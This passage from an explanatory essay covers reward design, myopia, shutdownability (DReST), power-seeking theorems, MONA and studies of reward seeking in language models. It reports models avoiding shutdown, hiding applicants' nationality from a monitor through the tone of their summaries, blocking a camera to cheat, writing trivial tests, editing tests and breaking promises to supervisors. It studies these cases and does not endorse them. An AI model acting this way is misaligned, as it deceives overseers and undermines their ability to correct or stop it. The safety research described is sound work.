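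The agent still has to perceive its needs. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the agents observe both their internal condition and their surroundings. If they observed only their surroundings, a hungry agent and a full one in the same place would have to behave alike.

### Habituation and comparison

A reward can also lose its effect through familiarity, without meeting any need. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* points out an apparent conflict. Theories of reinforcement predict that repeating a reward strengthens the behaviour that earns it, while theories of habituation predict that repeating a stimulus weakens the response to it. Both can be true if each reward strengthens the behaviour but later rewards strengthen it less.

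Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether habituation could help an agent learn. They gave simulated agents a reward with three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task, Q is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, ρ is an aspiration level that the designer chooses, and the w's are weights. The second part represents habituation, shrinking as the agent comes to expect the reward. The third part compares the reward with the aspiration level, so a reward below ρ counts as a loss.

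The agents searched for food on a grid of 49 squares and earned a reward of 1 for each visit to the food, or for each step spent there. The table shows the average total task reward for the best agent of each kind.

| Setting | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after reaching the food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
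| Agent can stay, but the food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made the agents explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square gives −0.95, so its value soon falls below that of untried squares, which start at 0. An agent that gets 0 for an empty square has no reason to prefer an untried one.

Habituation helped mainly when the food moved. At γ = 0.99, an ordinary agent that stays at the food comes to value that square at 100. After the food has gone, the value falls slowly, because the agent values the next step almost as highly as the current one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value takes about 690 unrewarded steps to halve. For an agent whose only reward is r − Q, the value never rises above about 1, and it halves in seven steps.

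This form of habituation works by shortening the agent's horizon. Suppose an agent has γ = 0.99 and its reward is r + 0.1(r − Q). Putting this reward into the learning rule and collecting the terms in Q shows that the agent learns the same values as an ordinary agent with γ = 0.9. In general, when w₁ = 1, as here, the discount factor becomes γ/(1 + w₂). Habituation would therefore get the agent in the button room to walk to the prize for the same reason that lowering γ would, and it would have the same disadvantages in tasks with distant rewards.

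On a grid of 169 squares, where food was harder to find, some agents that only compared began to avoid the food. Reaching it sent them back to the start. They had passed through the squares there so often, losing a little each time, that those squares had very low values. One agent next to the food took three steps to reach it instead of one. Adding habituation prevented this, because an agent that expects a bad result is positively surprised by a result of zero.

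Dubey and colleagues treat the modified reward f as a rough measure of the agent's happiness. By this measure, the successful agents were often unhappy. In a bandit problem where the payoffs drifted constantly, the best strategy raised the aspiration level at every step. It earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for an agent with task reward only, but its happiness kept falling. With ten nearly identical arms, agents that used comparison were unhappy and earned no more reward.

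In a task that never ends, subtracting the same ρ from every reward lowers all values equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent can therefore be "unhappy", in the sense that its rewards are always negative, and still have the same best policy as a contented agent. The gains depended on a well-chosen aspiration level, which the researchers found by searching over many values for each environment. In a bandit problem with fixed payoffs, a standard exploration method that favours uncertain arms did better than any of the comparing agents.

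### A drug that always surprises

In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a model of addiction in which the opposite happens. Normally, the TD error shrinks to zero as the critic learns to predict a reward. Redish suggested that addictive drugs, which raise dopamine directly, prevent this. In his model, taking the drug produces an error of

δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

where D is now the drug's direct effect on dopamine. Whatever the critic predicts, the error is never smaller than D.

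Suppose the drug gives an immediate reward of 1, nothing follows it, D is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.5. Once the predicted value has reached 1, each further dose raises it by 0.1, so after a hundred more doses it is 11. The value rises without limit even if the drug's pleasure stays the same. This growth depends on the "max". If the drug simply added 0.2 to the error, the value would settle at 1.2, as it would for an ordinary reward of 1.2.

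*Disordered gambling* cites some evidence that fits this account. In recordings from animals that gave themselves cocaine, dopamine responded to both the cue and the drug itself, whereas a fully predicted natural reward should produce little response. Tests in people have been less clear. The review also raises the obvious difficulty that people become addicted to gambling, although it delivers no drug.

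Other findings count against the model more directly. If an animal already knows that a light predicts a reward, it learns little about a tone presented together with the light, because it already expects the reward. Psychologists call this blocking. A drug that always produced an error should make the animal learn about the tone anyway, but *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which blocking occurs with drugs too. It also cites a finding that animals press a lever less after a smaller dose than expected, which suggests that drugs can produce negative errors.

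According to *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, earlier models of this kind also wrongly predict that punishment immediately after drug use will never deter an animal, even when it first starts using the drug. In experiments, animals become insensitive to such punishment only after prolonged use.

Lehmann and colleagues tested the model's central prediction, that dopamine neurons should respond much more strongly to drug cues than to other cues. They trained rats to associate one sound with sugar water and another with remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid, and recorded from individual neurons. The 21 dopamine neurons they compared responded about equally to the two sounds, although the rats would work harder for the drug. In rats that had received the opioid, dopamine neurons responded more strongly than in other rats, but they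 did so to the sugar cue and even to a sound that predicted nothing.

A general increase like this is hard to reconcile with an error tied to one drug. The study covered only opioids and male rats, so it doesn't rule out the model for cocaine. But an error that never fades now seems too simple to explain addiction in general. The model still illustrates well how an agent could become fixed on an action if its learning signal failed to adjust.

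### Fading rewards and shutdown

Engineers can also make a reward fade to prevent an agent from forming a preference. For example, an agent that can get more reward by running longer has a reason to delay its shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that reason by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing the same episode length.

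Their method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). A simulated agent collects coins on a small grid, where it can step on a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times in a row. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a number below 1 (not the trace parameter from earlier), a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this episode length, and k is the number of lengths available. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in an episode of that length, keeps longer episodes from giving more reward just because they contain more coins.

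With two lengths, λ = 0.9 and 32 runs, an agent that collects all it can but always picks the same length earns about 15.9. If it instead tosses a fair coin to pick the length, it earns 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, 32.9, but the agent can't alternate because the designers hide its earlier choices from it. An agent needs memory to learn when to leave the fading button, but DReST depends on the agent having none, so that choosing at random is its best available policy.

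An ordinary agent learned to press the delay button almost every time. The DReST agent pressed it about half the time and collected the best coin it could reach in the time it had. On a measure of randomness from 0 to 1, the ordinary agent scored 0.20 and the DReST agent scored 0.99.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended this to neural networks and new grids. DReST agents trained with PPO scored 0.75 for randomness on grids they had never seen, while ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents also collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 67% for ordinary agents. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to the training grids.

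Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent that chooses at random between lengths shouldn't end up resisting shutdown half the time, because resistance normally uses up something, such as effort or coins. They compare an agent that chose at random and then gave up effort or coins to influence the result to a person who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to bias it. They call their fuller argument somewhat speculative.

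A later account of the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, tests this on two language models with 8 billion parameters. After DReST training on simple choices between short and long tasks, the models answered a new kind of question, in which one option made a longer run more likely and raised the expected score, but lowered the score at every possible length. The average probability of choosing that option fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3 and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama 3.1. The training went too far with Llama 3.1, which became less likely to influence shutdown even when that would have improved its score at every length.

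A model can answer these multiple-choice questions without having any stake in staying on. But the answers show that a preference trained with fading rewards can carry over to situations where no reward is fading.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that the method gives up too much, because sometimes an agent should keep running to do more good. If a longer episode offers a thousand coins and a shorter one offers a single coin, a perfect DReST agent still picks each length half the time. It also still gets a perfect score for usefulness, since the measure compares it only with other agents that had the same amount of time. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Their reply, which they have not yet tested, is that in realistic settings, where an agent can rarely control how long it runs, DReST agents would act as if they couldn't affect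 the chance of shutdown and could still work well.

### Giving an AI what it wants

Developers could try to satisfy a trained model's wants so that those wants stop driving its behaviour, instead of making a reward fade in training. Some AI safety researchers have proposed this for wants that are easy to meet. For example, if a model cares about getting a high score from whatever grades its work, developers could promise it a high score on every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work.

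Suppose a full score is worth 1 to the model and being caught is worth 0. If honest work on a hard task would earn it 0.5 on average, cheating has the higher expected value when its chance of going unnoticed is above 50%. If the developers guarantee 0.95 for honest work, that threshold rises to 95%. If the model sees only an 80% chance that they will keep this promise, the guarantee is worth 0.76 to it, and the threshold drops to 76%.

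The proposal works only for wants that have a limit. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, an animal at its set point gains nothing from another meal, and the proposal assumes that the model has something like a set point too. A model that wanted ever more influence would not have one. Developers would have to find out whether a model's want has a limit, perhaps by offering it a choice between a certain reward and a gamble on a larger one. But a model may hide what it wants if it expects developers to train the want away.

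A model's behavior after satiation depends on its other motives. If it mostly seeks high scores but has a weaker motive to be helpful, a guaranteed score could let the helpful motive guide its behavior, and it might stop faking results on work that is hard to check. But if the weaker motive is to gain power, satisfying the stronger one would leave the dangerous motive guiding its behavior. Even supporters of satiation think it would be a bad idea in that case, and they don't expect it to contain systems far more capable than people.

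A satisfied model might also stop trying. Developers could train it to work hard despite the guarantee, but the training might teach it to treat the guaranteed score as normal and care only about the bonus. The developers would then have to offer more, because the model's aspiration level would have risen, as it did in Dubey and colleagues' most successful and least contented agents.

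## Myopia as a risk and as a safeguard

Developers who can't satisfy an agent's wants might instead try to keep it from planning far ahead. An agent that gives no weight to next year has no reason to deceive its supervisors now to gain power then. Some safety researchers therefore see myopia as a possible safeguard, but short horizons have also caused harm. Discounting made some language models fail at long tasks, and training on immediate ratings led a chatbot to invent product features.

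### Short-sighted training and short-sighted aims

A myopic training objective can produce an agent whose aims aren't myopic. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and argues that the training might produce the cognition but doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose a grandmaster scores each move of a chess program as soon as the program makes it, and the developers train on these scores with γ = 0. Training then reinforces each move based only on that move's own score. The program can still learn to prepare attacks ten moves ahead, because the grandmaster gives high scores to moves that prepare them.

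Training with a long horizon can also produce a short-sighted agent. Suppose an agent picks berries on a route where the largest berry within reach is always the best one to take next. Training with γ = 0.999 then favours the same moves as training with γ = 0, and the agent may learn only to grab the largest berry within reach. If it learns this and is then tested with a choice between one berry now and a full bush three steps away, it will take the berry.

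### Keeping options open

One argument for short horizons starts from what far-sighted agents have in common. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied which actions are best across many reward functions. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest value an agent can get from the state, and the average runs over the reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for being in the state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of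 the larger of two such numbers.

An agent's horizon affects how often shutdown is its best option. Suppose an agent can either shut down or walk through a corridor to a room with nine places where it can stay. All the rewards are again random. At γ = 0, the agent compares shutdown only with the corridor, so shutdown is best half the time. When γ is very close to 1, it compares shutdown with the best of the nine places, so shutdown is best only one time in ten.

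Turner and colleagues prove that some tendencies to keep options open hold at every γ when the options behind one action include an exact copy of those behind the other, with the same timing. The corridor doesn't meet this condition because it adds a step. Their broader results concern agents that maximise average reward, for which only the long run matters. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

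A low γ doesn't always remove the tendency. If the nine places were right beside the agent, shutdown would be best only one time in ten even at γ = 0. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that greedy policies might gather short-term power and Blackwell-optimal policies long-term power.

The theorems assume that the agent follows an optimal policy and can observe everything relevant in an environment with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by reassigning a set of rewards to the states in every possible way and counting each reassignment equally. They acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random, but think it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage power-seeking.

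In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this counting reveals little about how any real agent will behave. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. By the same counting, most reward functions would now favour Dreamland. If agents would go there, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland much like being switched off, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad adds that power in this sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales.

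This seriously weakens the theorems as a forecast of how often agents will resist shutdown. It matters less for comparing agents with different horizons, because an agent that gives no weight to later rewards gains nothing from options it could only use later, whatever its rewards are.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, explains a related 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They start with a reward function that favours shutdown, then swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning. If γ is high enough, the new function favours staying on. Suppose shutdown gives 1 per step and a room ten steps farther away gives 0.2 per step. After the swap, the agent heads for the room only if γ¹⁰ is above 0.2, so γ must be above about 0.85.

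Krakovna and Kramar conclude that agents will probably avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects this assumption because modern networks generalise from similar cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one.

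### Patience and the shutdown button

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley concludes that patience makes this harder, because the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button.

Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step while it runs, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button before the next step. If the agent blocks the button for good, it gains half of its future return, or 0.5γ/(1−γ). To block it, the agent would therefore give up nothing at γ = 0, but as much as 4.5 in immediate reward at γ = 0.9, 49.5 at γ = 0.99 and 499.5 at γ = 0.999.

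Thornley's first theorem rests on six assumptions. Five are fairly standard conditions on rational choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, and it must plan by predicting its own later choices. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to press it if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

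*Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A request is evidence that something may be badly wrong. Suppose the agent above has γ = 0.99, so running on is worth 99. If the agent concludes from a request that running on carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000, the value of running on falls to 0.9 × 99 − 100, or about −11, and the agent should prefer to stop. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also mind disobeying a request, which would violate the sixth assumption.

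Both replies depend on the agent having roughly decent aims. Thornley argues that it is hard to train agents that always do what people want, and also hard to train a specific aversion to tampering with the shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* answers that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience without being indifferent to catastrophe. This seems right, but the outcome still depends on what the agent cares about. A short horizon was attractive because it might help even when developers get that wrong.

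However, an agent doesn't need a long horizon to avoid shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reviews a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Shutdown would only have stopped them from finishing the list, so caring about the present task was enough reason to avoid it. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared, so unclear instructions may have caused some of it.

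### How MONA works

A method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) tries to combine a short training horizon with useful long-term behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent carries out an undesired plan whose steps earn high reward only in combination. Training takes four steps:

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing a set of tests for a program.
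2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The training system adds this judgement, the approval, to any reward the action earned immediately.
4. The system treats the action as an episode of its own and reinforces it only according to that sum.

Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the discounted return, while MONA uses

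r_MONA = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. An action that prepares a later trick earns nothing from the trick itself. Training reinforces it only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea. This makes the overseer's foresight, rather than the agent's own experience of what pays, the source of long-term planning.

If the approval equals the true value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds that policy. Ideal reward shaping lets an agent with γ = 0 choose correctly for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

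### Three tests of MONA

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in the two that used language models. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program earned reward for passing Gemini's own tests. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then a program that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, good-quality tests. On average over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but produced better programs.

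In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers rigged the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

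The ordinary model scored above 0.4 while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. Given a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary stressed how little money was left over. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance.

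The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid of sixteen squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every other step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should get only one. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. If the honest solution takes 5 steps and the trick takes 20, their undiscounted returns are 0.96 and 1.82.

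The approval came from the value function of a policy that pushed in only one box. With a horizon of one step, the agent behaved as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, there were some horizons at which it performed well without blocking the camera. In versions where blocking the camera required several boxes, and therefore more steps, longer horizons stayed safe.

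MONA can also remove bad behavior that an agent has already learned. When the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to train a new agent. So MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the released results for agents trained with PPO and then replaced the exact approval with approval from small trained classifiers.

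| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best trained classifiers | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the original contrast using the original data, not a full new run. One of the three ordinary runs in the original experiment never learned to cheat, so cheating isn't inevitable even with a long horizon. The last row is weak evidence for safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Heath trained these agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training could improve their performance or bring the cheating back.

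### The price of MONA

An agent trained with MONA will miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding that move. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, in which developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking. They expected it to become more useful as agents learn plans that people can't evaluate.

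MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge reliably, but if the steps are too small, it may be hard to tell whether any one is useful.

Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. Longer horizons usually make agents more capable and give them more opportunities for multi-step reward hacking, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a worse path and earns −91.

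### Foresight or hindsight

MONA depends on the overseer not using actual outcomes. To test this, the researchers changed the source of approval in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the result of that decision was used as the approval. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality again, because it could still influence the frozen model's decisions through the tone of the summary, even though it was no longer cooperating with its own later self.

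Hindsight helps most when the agent can't manipulate the outcome, and it becomes risky when the agent can. This explains the apparent conflict with the shopping experiment of Liang and colleagues, in which showing evaluators the outcome made chatbots more honest. The shopping chatbot could only mislead its evaluator about the outcome, while the loan agent influenced the outcome itself, through a channel nobody was checking.

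An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to accept this problem and use other methods to help overseers judge single steps. This is a reasonable choice for an agent that may become better than people at long-term planning, but it does little to protect users from a chatbot that is already good at flattery.

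### Incentives that cross episodes

Limiting the horizon of each update doesn't remove long-term incentives if another part of training restores them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) consider a recommendation system that developers judge by how well it predicts users' clicks. The system can improve its predictions by learning what users like, or by changing the users until they are easier to predict. Changing the users is an example of what they call auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden as long as the system doesn't act on it, but a change in the training method can reveal it.

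Suppose developers run twenty versions of the system, each with its own group of users, and train them all with γ = 0. Once a month they replace the least accurate versions with copies of the most accurate one. No single update rewards a version for narrowing its users' tastes. But a version that happens to narrow them will make better predictions the following month, and the developers will copy it. The monthly copying therefore gives the system a horizon of at least a month, even though γ is still 0.

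*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a simpler case. Pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current episode but lowers its reward in the next by 10. Training each action with γ = 0 favours pressing. But in the long run, an agent that always presses averages −9 per episode, while one that never presses averages 0. Developers who keep the agents with the best average will therefore select those that refrain. The post uses refraining to represent deception, because both involve giving up reward now for more later. One commenter expects selection among whole policies to encourage this kind of cooperation across episodes, and ordinary policy-gradient training to discourage it.

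### Myopic agents that reason their way past myopia

The post also argues that an agent that cares only about reward in the present episode might refrain from pressing if it regards its earlier self as a near-copy that will have made the same choice. If both press, the agent gets 1 − 10 = −9 in this episode, and if both refrain, it gets 0. Refraining doesn't cause the earlier self to refrain, but an agent may treat its own choice as evidence about the earlier one. This is a form of superrationality, the idea that similar reasoners should choose as if they were choosing for all of them.

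Another route is uncertainty about time. Suppose pressing the button gives a reward of 1 now but subtracts 10 from the reward of every agent that exists after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know the current step won't press it if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step 1,000 has passed. Similarly, an agent that can't tell whether it is still in training might behave deceptively because of what it could gain if developers have already released it.

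In a third case, the agent can end the run for a reward of 1, or lose 1 so that the previous episode's agent gains 10. Ending the run looks better for an agent that cares only about the present. But the agent might suspect that its past self is simulating it to decide whether it should exist, and it might accept the loss to pass the test.

A myopic agent can also have the wrong goal. An agent whose only aim at every moment is to leave the button alone will never press it, however little the agent cares about the future. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so myopia alone isn't enough to show that an agent is safe. According to the post, such goals are unlikely in practice because training would have no easy path to them.

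These arguments are thought experiments, and they apply only to agents that reason about copies of themselves or their own place in time, which a simple game-playing agent does not do. The post proposes giving agents a deliberately limited way of making decisions that ignores these considerations, but one commenter thinks this would be about as hard as aligning the agents.

### Time preferences in language models

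Researchers have also asked trained language models to choose between money now and money later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that the models discounted later money roughly hyperbolically, as people do. The paper also concludes that language models have coherent value systems, and that larger models' value systems are more coherent.

*LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted a hyperbolic discounting curve to language models' choices about sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. All the models discounted later money more steeply than people do. No single discount rate is correct, since a sensible choice depends on interest rates among other things, but the study judged the models' choices more irrational than rational.

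The discount factor used in training doesn't explain these curves. A single γ would produce an exponential curve, not a hyperbolic one, and most recipes for language models set γ to 1. When training does discount rewards, it measures delay in tokens, turns or attempts, while the questions are about months and years. The models may have learned the pattern from human writing, but copying alone wouldn't explain why they were less patient than people. A model may also answer as it predicts a person would, in which case its answer is a poor guide to how the model itself would act on a long task.

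Both studies tested models that were already trained, so their results can't settle whether the timing of training rewards played any part. A direct test would train copies of the same model with different discount factors (γ), then give each copy the same choices about money and the same long tasks. If the copies differed on the tasks but not on the money, that would suggest that γ had changed how they handle long tasks without changing what they say about the future.

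## Reward seeking and how far ahead it looks

A test of patience would show how far ahead a model looks, but not what it wants. Reinforcement learning might make models want reward itself. Such a model's behavior would depend partly on whether it cared only about the reward for its present task or also about later rewards.

### Does training make agents want reward?

Alex Turner, one of the researchers behind the power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that trained agents generally don't aim at reward. In his account, reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. If a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts litter in a bin, this strengthens the computations that spot litter and pick it up. The robot may later discover the button and work out that pressing it would change its own network. But by then it cares about tidying up, so it has a reason not to press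 the button, because doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the litter on the floor.

Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. The agent that ran past the coin had the same kind of training history. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Proofs that some learning algorithms find the policy with the highest return assume that the agent tries every action often enough, but a real robot may never press the button during training.

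Critics replied that some agents plan. A program that simulates possible moves and picks the one with the highest predicted reward is literally aiming at reward, and an agent without a built-in search could learn to do something similar. If the agent understands its situation well, doing whatever will be rewarded earns at least as much reward as doing the task, and more whenever the grader makes a mistake, so training should gradually favour reward seeking. Critics also doubted that people are a good comparison, because reward learning is only one of many things that shape what a person wants.

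A simple model shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a language model approaches each task in one of two ways, by thinking about what will be rewarded or by thinking only about the task. Policy-gradient training then pushes it towards thinking about reward by an average amount proportional to

p(1 − p)Δ

where p is the probability that it thinks about reward, and Δ is the extra reward it earns by doing so. If the model never thinks about reward, p is zero and there is nothing to strengthen, as Turner argued. If the grader never makes a mistake that such thinking could exploit, Δ is zero and there is no push either. But suppose the grader makes such a mistake on one task in twenty, so that Δ is 0.05. The push is then 0.0005 when p is 1% and 0.0125 when p is 50%, about 25 times as strong. Reward seeking would start slowly and then speed up.

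*Physics of RL* rests on the same idea, that a pattern of thought becomes more common in training if it goes with high reward. This doesn't single out reward seeking, because training could also reinforce the behavior of a model with a patchwork of habits or one with some long-term goal, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that a model's aims may also change when it reflects on them, and that this might be the main influence.

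### Models that already know about reward

Turner's original argument assumed that an agent forms other aims before it has any idea of reward. Language models don't fit this assumption because they train on text about reward and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, which means p starts above zero in the simple model. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

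OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its model o3 reasoned more and more about how its work was graded or rewarded during a stretch of training that aimed to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. The increase also appeared in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. In one passage the model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation", which suggests a short horizon. But this is a single passage, and the model used words such as "reward", "grade" and "score" loosely.

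Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, trained models in an artificial environment called MoneyWorld, with a display of how much the model was earning. The trained models chased the displayed payoff in new kinds of task, even when that meant doing the task itself less well. Models that had never seen the display stayed honest. The training tasks had nothing to do with safety, but when the display showed a payoff for an unsafe action, the trained models gave up the safe action they otherwise always chose. They went back to it when the researchers hid the display.

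This shows that a model can learn to follow a visible sign of reward and keep following it in situations unlike its training. Turner's account can explain this too, because following the display earned reward in training. Following a number on a screen also differs from seeking the number the training system uses for its updates, which the model never sees.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

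A model can act on beliefs about reward without writing them down, so its written reasoning does not reliably show them. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what models believed about the grader, the program that scores their work, and measured how the models' behaviour changed.

They started with two copies of the same model. One copy trained on documents about a world in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy trained on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy read about 9,200 invented articles, memos and transcripts. These described what the grader and the users liked, but were written to avoid showing a model acting on it. Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

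gap = (share of comprehensions if the grader prefers them) − (share if the users prefer them)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, one that always follows the users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

The method needs two parties with opposite preferences. When the researchers described only one party's preference in early trials, the models tended to assume that the others agreed. A model whose goal was to please users would then have followed the grader's preference too and looked like a reward seeker.

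The full study also used two other choices of coding style, and it set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome this.

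The researchers then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, of o3 from training meant to improve its abilities. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was set against. This growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. The gaps between the other parties changed much less.

Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. At the late checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. At the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

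Finally, the researchers measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. These models had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their programs.

| Model | What the gap measures | Comparison | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Broken promises | Early and late checkpoints | 16 points | 78 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | Comprehensions | Before and after learning to cheat | 33 points | 86 points |
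| Kimi K2.5 | Comprehensions | Before and after learning to cheat | 2 points | 15 points |

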